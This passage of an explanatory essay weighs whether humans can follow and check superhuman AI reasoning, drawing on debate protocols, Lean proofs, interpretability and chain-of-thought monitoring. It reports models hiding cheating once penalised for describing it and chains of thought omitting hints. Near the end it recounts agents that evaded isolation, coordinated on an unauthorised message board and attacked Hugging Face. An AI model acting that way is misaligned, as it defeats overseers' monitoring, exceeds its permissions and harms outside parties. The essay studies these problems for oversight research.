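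*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the error. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. To challenge an estimate, the prover picks that claim and marks the estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Both models gain or lose points in every round.

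Suppose the prover offers a hundred claims of which one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each of them 99%. On average that is exactly right, so the prover gains nothing by disputing any particular estimate. But if the claims were independent, the chance that all hundred are true would be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. A prover that hides its mistake so well that it can't find it itself no longer benefits from having done so.

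An honest prover can face the same problem. If all hundred claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still give each a probability of 99%, and the prover gains only one percentage point by disputing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true conclusions have *stable* arguments, ones whose conclusion stays the same if all the estimates are slightly off. They prove that an honest debater can win under this assumption if its computing power is comparable to its opponent's.

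The forecast of winter demand is stable, unlike the claim about switches. Stable arguments look a lot like those for which checking an ordinary sample already works fairly well, so it isn't clear how much of the operator's problem the new rules solve. The support for the rules is mathematical, and researchers still have to find out whether real models would argue honestly under them.

OSVerify, a recent system, uses a simpler division of labour, in which one agent proposes errors in a mathematical paper and another checks whether they are real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found serious mistakes in each of 11 papers written by an OpenAI model. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. This is good evidence that AI critics can find bad steps that people would struggle to find, but it doesn't show how many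 the critics missed.

### Proofs too long to read

Since 1976, mathematicians have dealt with proofs too long for a person to read. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, far too many to work through by hand, and used a computer to check them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that people devised the strategy and the computer only worked faster than a person could.

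The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what a proof is. Until then, a mathematician could go through all of a proof and be convinced by it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who publishes many proofs that other Martian mathematicians can follow. Simon then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone to read, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought that people who accept a computer's calculation are in a similar position, because they rely on its track record, as scientists rely on a laboratory instrument.

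A proof checker would be better for the Martians than a record, because they would no longer need to trust Simon, only a program short enough for some of them to read. In the language Lean, this program is called the kernel, and it checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

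The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take around 24 working years to read at ten seconds a line. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day, using several independent checkers. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

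People can deliberately produce reasoning that nobody has followed as a whole and still have excellent grounds to trust the result, because anyone with training can check each step. A large collective has done something similar. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for some 88 hours in September 2026 and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They produced around 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read. Nobody had to read them all, because the agents' result came with a proof in Lean.

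### What mathematicians made of the October papers

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unnamed model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the papers' main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers. One argument had a wrong plus or minus sign, and two other papers used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI corrected another fourteen. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty papers in his area and told New Scientist that seven seemed notable. Only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the papers to be right or repairable but worried about the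 unchecked half.

Some of the papers were impossible for their readers to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said of the paper on one of his favourite problems that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Others were delighted, and Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era. Both reactions make sense, since a paper can contain a great result without helping readers decide whether to believe it. Later that month OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists tried to confirm that it was correct.

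Even a Lean proof may not support the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two proved some intermediate results differently. They show how this can happen with a much easier problem. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

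The faulty proof factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but the proof that people could read was still wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem OpenAI posed, so the mismatch probably isn't fatal. But if an engineer checks a planner's calculations and then reads its summary, the summary may describe a different plan from the one the engineer checked.

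### What a plan for the world lacks

The Lean communities could certify Alpöge's proof without following it because they knew exactly what it was supposed to prove. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean that people can read. Software confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the same statement, and that the proof assumed only the three standard axioms.

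Such a statement is hard to get right, even when mathematicians have tried to make it exact. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand. After the translations had been reviewed, AI models found mistakes in 11 of them. Seven other theorems were false as published because they left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Another public collection of 3,604 statements has needed 511 corrections.

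The operator of the power network can state some demands exactly. It can ask for a proof that no line will carry more than its rated load if any single component fails, and a computer can check that proof against a model of the network. The proof would still depend on whether the ratings are right and whether the model includes the flooded road. But nobody has an exact definition of a good plan. When Christiano and colleagues discuss how to choose between two designs for a city's public transport, they split the question into usefulness, cost and risk, and note that combining the answers takes value judgments. They designed amplification for problems that can't be stated exactly, so its users lack the exact statement that makes a Lean proof so trustworthy.

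A plan can also fail when every step is correct. The kernel checks that the smaller theorems imply the larger one, so a gap in the proof counts as an error. But in the tree of engineers, someone with ten minutes decides which ten questions to ask. If she asks about hospitals, costs and overloaded lines, and nobody asks where the outages have moved, all 1,111,111 answers can be correct while the villages have no power. A debater could raise the missing question, provided that it has information about the villages and the judge agrees that they matter.

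## Whether its reasoning must stay beyond human understanding

If the engineers understood why the planner chose its changes, they might think to ask about the villages. Yampolskiy gives several arguments that people will never fully understand some of a superintelligent system's decisions, however good their tools become. Hayek and the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth have argued for related limits. Most of these arguments concern complete understanding, but partial understanding may be enough for the engineers.

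### Minds with more states than a brain

Yampolskiy's counting argument starts from the idea that every possible mind corresponds to a whole number, as every computer file does. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some minds must have far more possible states than a human brain. Three light switches have only eight settings, so if they were used to record which floor of a nine-storey building a lift is on, at least two floors would have to share a setting. In the same way, a human brain has to represent some different states of a larger mind as if they were the same, and Yampolskiy concludes that it can never fully understand that mind.

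The counting is correct, but it would also show that nobody can understand a litre of air. The air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and no brain could keep track of where they all are. Physicists can still predict its pressure $P$ from its volume $V$, its temperature $T$, the amount of gas $n$ and a constant $R$:

$$PV = nRT$$

If you halve the volume of a gas and keep the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. This rule, Boyle's law, treats an enormous number of arrangements of molecules as the same, just as the switches treat two floors as the same. People understand most things by ignoring differences in this way.

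The gas law works because the differences between molecules average out. The differences between forty thousand changes to a power network may not, since one wrongly set switch can cut off a hospital. Engineers can therefore understand the plan by abstraction only if the details they ignore don't affect what they want to know, which they can't determine by counting states.

Hayek reached a similar conclusion in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought of the brain as an apparatus for classifying things, and argued that any such apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, a brain could never fully explain itself, let alone a more complex mind. The argument has some merit. A machine that sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no properties must be able to distinguish $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of parcel, though each parcel is only one kind.

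But the machine needs that complexity only for the properties it sorts by. A bathroom scale can show whether somebody weighs more than 80 kilograms, even though people are much more complex than scales. Hayek's claim is plausible for a classifier that has to register everything about an object. He himself thought that people could explain the principle on which the brain works, but never every detail. The engineers could likewise learn how the planner generally chooses between repairs without being able to retrace each choice.

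### Decisions with no short explanation

An explanation is useless unless it is simpler than a copy of the whole system. By Yampolskiy's standard, it must also keep everything relevant to the decision. He therefore compares explaining to lossless compression, which makes a file smaller but lets you recover the original exactly.

No method can do this for every file. There are eight strings of three bits, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. At least one of the eight therefore has no shorter string to stand for it. For strings of $N$ bits, the number of shorter strings is

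$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$$

which is always one too few. Most strings hardly compress at all. Any given method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand of them by more than ten bits.

Chess seems to have real examples of such decisions. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In the longest win, checkmate takes 549 moves, and strong players can't see the point of many of them. Perhaps the only reason for such a move is that the computer checked the alternatives and they were worse. A superintelligence might have no better explanation, in which case the players haven't missed any deep reasoning.

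The compression argument shows that some decisions may be like this, but not that the important ones are. Most strings look random, but a trained model has picked up regularities from its data. A particular decision may also depend on only a small part of the model. An explanation can leave things out without misleading anyone if it also gives a limit on how much they matter. The lender whose network weighs a hundred facts could tell an applicant that two of them decided the result and that the other ninety-eight together could not have changed it. This would accurately answer the applicant's question without reproducing the network.

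Yampolskiy considers whether a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He advises against this because the best decision may be one it can't explain, and choosing a worse one may be unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on how much worse the decision is. If a plan the engineers can follow prevents 95 outages and one they can't follow prevents 100, the operator might reasonably accept five more outages for a plan whose faults somebody can find. A doctor choosing between treatments for a fatal disease might prefer the one that works better, even if it can't be explained.

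Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unproved, so Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. But any decision a machine has made came from a computation, and a record of that computation explains how the machine reached it, even if nobody can prove that the decision was right. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his comparison may not preserve what the decisions are about.

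### Ideas that nobody is clever enough for

Yampolskiy's argument from levels of intelligence is closer to why most people doubt that humans could follow a superintelligence. Universities use entrance tests because some courses are too hard for some students. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about a seed and an egg because she wouldn't understand an accurate account. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a child. He predicts that nobody will understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high, and says the practical limit may be much lower.

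IQ is a poor measure for this purpose because it ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how difficult ideas are. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, expected in about one person in $10^{23}$. No test could measure such a score, and nobody knows how to tell whether a concept requires one. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing one. Similarly, many students can follow a proof that only one person in history was able to find.

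Another problem with the comparison to a child is that children grow up. A dog would be a better example, since no amount of teaching will make it understand fertilisation. But people, unlike dogs, have language and writing, which help them get round some of the limits of their brains. Yampolskiy points out that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. Someone with a notebook can work with far more than seven, though slowly. Yampolskiy concedes that people might match the machine in theory, given unlimited time, and says only that they would fail in practice.

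### What a group cannot prove about itself

Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to derive a limit on comprehension from the mathematics of halting. He uses "agent" to mean anything from a person or a robot to a group of people with computers. His agents can make mistakes, which avoids a standard objection to applying Gödel's theorem to people.

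The theorem is about software that tries to answer halting questions. If an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about the software's reliability, the agent can also deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve such questions.

The proof uses a version of `contrary` that gets the software's prediction and then does the opposite. The software will either give a wrong answer or never answer. If the answer is wrong, an agent that can prove this knows that the opposite is right. If the software never answers, `contrary` waits forever, and an agent that can prove this knows that `contrary` never stops. Either way, the agent can settle a question that the software can't. So if software is as good at these questions as the agent is, the agent can't deduce all the required facts about it. This would apply to a perfect simulation of the agent.

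Proving those facts is very demanding, because the agent must be able to prove, for every possible program, whether the software's answer is right. Charlesworth gives software that answers "it stops" to every question as an example of a very fallible system. A child could understand this software, but proving which of its answers are right would require solving the halting problem for every program. People can therefore fail Charlesworth's test for a system that they understand well in the ordinary sense.

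Charlesworth connects the theorem with understanding in general through a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that a person doesn't really understand something until after teaching it to a computer. On this view, fully understanding a mind would require being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it. In 2014 Charlesworth took no position on whether Knuth was right. He also granted that the theorem seems to limit only how well an agent can comprehend itself. But he pointed out that Gödel's theorem looked just as narrow in 1931, and mathematicians later found unprovable statements in ordinary mathematics.

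Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, uses a related theorem to argue that the limit applies to groups as well as individuals. Suppose software could predict exactly how the operator's engineers, working as a team without outside help, would answer any question. If this software replaced `halts` in `contrary`, and the team were asked whether the resulting program would stop, either answer would be wrong. If they never answered, the program would run for ever, and they would have failed to say so. Charlesworth concludes that no group of people could fully master an AI system that accurately simulates their collective thinking.

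The argument works for a team of any finite size, but the team's blind spot is small. An engineer from another company could often answer correctly by waiting for the team's answer and giving the opposite one. The planner also isn't a simulation of the engineers. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if a group couldn't understand an AI system superior to itself, but his theorem doesn't prove that it couldn't. Failing to answer one contrived question about a program also doesn't prevent the team from finding out why the planner moved the outages.

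### Whether people can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to Yampolskiy's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, because they can create new explanations of any kind. This makes them universal in a similar way to an ordinary computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. The only obstacles, in his view, are speed and memory, and people can use technology to get more of both. Deutsch considers the claim that some things are explicable but forever closed to us no better than a belief in the supernatural.

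Speed and memory are serious obstacles, though. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does roughly two trillion additions and multiplications to write one. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to work out a single token. Even then, she wouldn't understand the token, just as a helper who passes notes to the left doesn't understand the plan.

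Deutsch could fairly reply that a list of operations isn't an explanation, and that a good explanation would be far shorter. But the seven-piece chess endings suggest that sometimes no short explanation exists, and in those cases his claim holds only because it is limited to things that can be explained. Yampolskiy is mostly talking about people with ordinary amounts of time and no technology added to their brains, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch's argument doesn't imply that the engineers could understand the reasoning in the few weeks they have.

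Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence is understandable but that nobody understands it yet. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an ancient philosopher who watches a hundred logs burn, no two alike. He may be right that nobody will ever predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float away, but he would be wrong to conclude that nobody will ever understand fire. He has missed that fires keep happening in similar ways, which suggests a common cause.

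They see a similar clue in intelligence. Human brains evolved when people were making hand axes, yet people later designed nuclear reactors without needing a special brain region for it. If every task had required its own machinery, there might be no general principles to find. They also point out that people understand all the principles behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because programmers wrote it by hand. So people can understand how a machine works even when it is superhuman, at least in a narrow field.

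They also argue that scientists have often been wrong when they declared things beyond explanation. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that living things required a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Such errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, though solved mysteries are easier to remember than unsolved ones.

But Yudkowsky and Soares don't extend their optimism to every mind. They allow that ChatGPT might still be hard to understand after decades of study. A language model may produce the same behaviour in a thousand different places inside it, for reasons that have little to do with each other. A science of intelligence could therefore explain how a planner might work without explaining the operator's own planner, which may also be hard to understand if it is made of trained agents.

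### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is one way to test whether people can learn the concepts a superhuman machine uses. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns of activity inside its network. So a system trained without human games can still arrive at some of the same concepts as people.

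In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for ideas that people didn't have. They took positions in which AlphaZero had preferred one line of play to others, and searched for directions in the network's internal activity that were more strongly present along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, and favoured directions that involved few parts of the network so that each candidate would be a single idea.

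This method produced far too many candidate concepts. Some were familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which they couldn't reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

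The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four improved. One solved none of 12 puzzles before the lesson and five of 12 afterwards. The others went from four of 12 to seven of 12, from three of 12 to five of 12, and from six of 16 to seven of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

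In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, which weakened the Black king, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less, and continued developing its other pieces. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. A strong player can follow this explanation, but the grandmaster hadn't found the idea himself.

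An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This seems right for some of that knowledge. But the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the experiment can't show how much of the rest people could learn. The study also had a small sample of four people and no comparison group that practised without learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though world champions already do that.

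It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They could find more of AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers weren't sure that their descriptions fully captured the concepts. Perhaps people understand most skills this way. Chess is also an easier case, because its experts have spent decades on one small, unchanging game and a computer can check every answer. The grid operator's engineers have no such puzzles and much less time to practise.

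### How much of a language model people can trace

A planner made of language models is harder to study than AlphaZero because its members deal with so many subjects. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model gets from a question to an answer. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of the network. Each unit in the substitute tended to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers could then draw a diagram showing which units had influenced which.

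When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their diagram of the model's computation showed an intermediate step for Texas before the answer, Austin. To check this, they replaced the model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This test is much better evidence than a plausible diagram alone, because it shows that the step affected the answer.

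The researchers also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People could easily understand the real method, but they couldn't have learned it from the model's account.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured a fraction of the computation, and they needed a few hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. So at that time people could explain parts of what a fairly small commercial model did, but not most of it. These figures suggest that the problem is not nearly solved, but they don't show that it can't be solved, since the researchers had no comparable method for language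 models a few years earlier. The proportion people can explain could rise with better tools or fall with larger models that use stranger methods.

### Whether models will go on thinking in words

Engineers can learn much more quickly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several AI companies and research institutes, called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They argued that hard reasoning should appear in the text because the usual kind of language model has a fixed number of layers to process each token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than those layers can handle, the model has to write intermediate results in the text, the only place it can store them.

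A readable chain of thought can still omit the real reason for an answer. In another study from 2025, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of them, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These questions were easy enough for the models to use a hint without writing about it, so the results don't refute Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard problems.

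Training can make this worse. Researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, so it could also become harder to read. Developers might even replace the text with lists of numbers that the model passes back to itself. These could hold more information than words, but nobody could read them directly.

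In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chains of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, were less monitorable than those of earlier models. Korbak and colleagues had warned about a change in this direction, and it is evidence against the idea that readability stays the same as models improve. But the change came from how people built and trained this particular model, not from a mathematical necessity. They could build the next one differently, though it might be less capable. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

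## Whether a collective is harder to follow than its members

A collective may be easier to follow than one large mind doing the same work, because its members have to exchange messages. Even if developers let each model reason in lists of numbers, whoever runs the collective can require the messages to be in words. The opposite view is that a collective is harder to follow, because its decisions come from how its members affect each other. The grid operator's engineers might then read every message without finding an explanation of the plan, because no agent wrote one.

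### How a swarm of bees chooses a nest

Honey bees make decisions of this sort when a colony divides in spring. The queen leaves with thousands of other bees, and they cluster together, typically on a branch, while scouts search for a new home. Much of what biologists know about the search comes from Thomas Seeley, who studied swarms for decades.

A scout that finds a promising hollow returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*, which shows other bees the direction and distance of the site. She dances more intensely for a better site, so it attracts more visitors, and some of them dance for it too. Every scout stops dancing after a while, however good her site is, so a poor site drops out unless its few dancers find replacements. A scout that supports one site may give a *stop signal* to a dancer for another, by butting her with the head and beeping briefly. A dancer that receives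 several of these signals gives up her site. The swarm has decided when one site has a certain number of supporters, called the *quorum*.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* sets out a mathematical model of this process. With two sites, A and B, the share of scouts committed to A changes like this:

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = \gamma_A x_u - \alpha_A x_A + \rho_A x_u x_A - \beta x_A x_B$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and $x_u$ is the uncommitted share. The four terms stand for scouts that find A by themselves, scouts that lose interest in it, scouts that A's dancers recruit, and scouts that give up A because of stop signals from B's supporters. If each site has 20% of the scouts, and the recruitment rate $\rho$ is 1 an hour for A but only 0.5 for B, A recruits 12% of all scouts an hour and B recruits 6%. Stop signals take the same number of scouts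 from each site, but once A is ahead, that number is a larger share of B's supporters.

According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, bee swarms consistently agree on the best nest site, even though most of the bees never visit any site and most of those that do visit only one. No bee has to compare the sites, and no scout knows how they rank, because the ranking exists only in the changing numbers of bees dancing for each one.

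People can still explain the swarm's choice. Scouts report by dancing in public, so anyone who can read the dances can learn which sites a swarm is considering. *The neglected bee trees* describes how researchers did this in 2017 with three swarms near the Hainich forest in Germany. Biologists have found a similar process in *Temnothorax* ants, which don't dance. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how ant scouts lead nestmates to a new site one at a time, and pause longer between recruits if the site is poor. Once enough scouts are recruiting for the same site, they start carrying nestmates there, which is faster. In both cases the decision lies in the interaction between members, and outsiders understand it better than any member does.

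### The member's view and the outsider's view

*Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that a honey bee meets only a few others in a given time and acts on what it learns locally. A biologist can film the whole cluster, move the nest boxes and try again with another swarm. Similarly, a Sumerian scribe saw only part of the economy he worked in, but a modern economist can study that economy as a whole.

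Whether people would see a superintelligent collective from outside depends partly on whether they belong to it. In a market of people and agents, a person is one of the members and sees little beyond her own trades and the prices. An outside observer would need a record of all the trades, but when the agents of many firms hire each other, each firm may keep only its own part of that record.

The grid operator has the whole record and could rerun the planner without one agent's messages to see whether the plan changes, much as a biologist moves a nest box. But bees have few signals, whereas the agents can write about anything. The biologist is also much cleverer than a bee, and the engineers may have no such advantage over the agents. A swarm makes one choice between a few sites, while the plan contains forty thousand changes. The engineers are also no longer entirely outsiders if the agents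 ask them questions and adjust the plan to their answers.

### Measuring what no member holds

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a group's information appears only when its members are considered together. In his game, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

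Agents that all react in the same way usually fail. Suppose ten agents must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 103. If they all guess 12, the total of 120 is too high, and if they all drop to 8, the total of 80 is too low. No shared guess can work, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To succeed, some agents have to keep their guesses while others change theirs.

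Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that two sources give together but neither gives alone. A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor is a simple example. If you know the position of one switch, you still have no idea whether the lamp is on, but if you know both, you can be certain. Riedl sorted each agent's guesses into high and low, and measured how much the guesses of two agents reveal about what both will guess next. This information has four parts:

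$$I = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

$U_1$ is the information that only the first agent's guess reveals, $U_2$ is the information that only the second agent's guess reveals, $R$ is the information that either guess would reveal on its own, and $S$ is the synergy. For the lamp, $S$ is one bit and the other three parts are zero.

Riedl ran 600 groups of agents. A third received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and values. In the rest, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl shuffled the records to break any real connection between the agents, and all three sets of groups showed more synergy than the shuffled records did.

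The evidence for this comes from the groups taken together. On one of Riedl's tests, only about 3.5% of groups stood out individually, at a level about 5% would reach by chance alone. The three sets of groups succeeded about equally often. Neither synergy nor the overlap $R$ predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl tested only this one game and didn't try to show that a group beats a single agent.

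Riedl's groups coordinated without sending any messages, so anyone relying on messages to monitor them would have missed the coordination. But Riedl detected it from outside, using only the record of guesses. The coordination was also fairly simple. In the groups instructed to think about others, the guesses of three agents helped to predict how far off the group would be next, but hardly better than the guesses of the best two of the three. Riedl's explanation is that each agent adjusted to the shared feedback rather than to particular other agents.

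*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should make measurements like Riedl's before claiming that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. The measurements would be less useful to the grid operator. They show how much information two agents hold jointly, but not what it is about, so the engineers couldn't tell from a high score that the planner had moved outages to the villages. The work also grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, but a thousand form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

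### A group inside one model

Comparing a collective with its members assumes that each member is a single mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, models rewarded for right answers started to write their reasoning as a conversation.

Researchers collected the written reasoning of two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems. Another model then counted how often the text contained questions with answers, changes in point of view, or disagreements. All of these were much more common than in the text of similar models without that training, even when the texts were the same length. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, the counting model identified seven voices in its reasoning. One suggested new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated"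 wasn't in the original.

Counting voices requires interpretation, so Kim and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned about 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, but only 69% when there were four.

They also altered the internal activity of a smaller model while it played an arithmetic game. For example, the model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it could do with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening a pattern of activity that usually goes with conversational exclamations such as "Oh!" made the reasoning more argumentative and raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Most other conversational patterns helped much less, so the result doesn't show that conversational language in general improves accuracy.

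Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such a text records a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. If it records a group, the grid operator has a thousand small collectives, and following a collective differs only in degree from following a member.

A collective's reasoning is still harder to follow in practice. One model's internal argument appears in order in a single text, whereas the reasoning of a thousand agents is spread over a thousand texts. A message in one text may answer something in another and change what happens in a third, so the engineers must put these pieces in order before they can follow the argument.

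### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, investigators had to do this for a real collective. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. The test's developers had made many of the tasks impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to write to each other on an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

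Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, with most of the record missing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events without finding out which model was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Until then, Hugging Face could list what the agents had done on its systems but had none of their messages or reasoning.

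The first explanation was that the agents wanted to cheat. Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. That explanation was plausible, but a fuller record later changed the emphasis.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, one person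 would need about 60 working years to read them all.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

The investigators reconstructed the incident day by day. They identified the agent that started the board and the one that sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also traced how the agents developed rules for working together, including personal mailboxes, vetoes and signatures that proved who had written a message. They looked for the senders of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the senders of well over 95% of the board's traffic.

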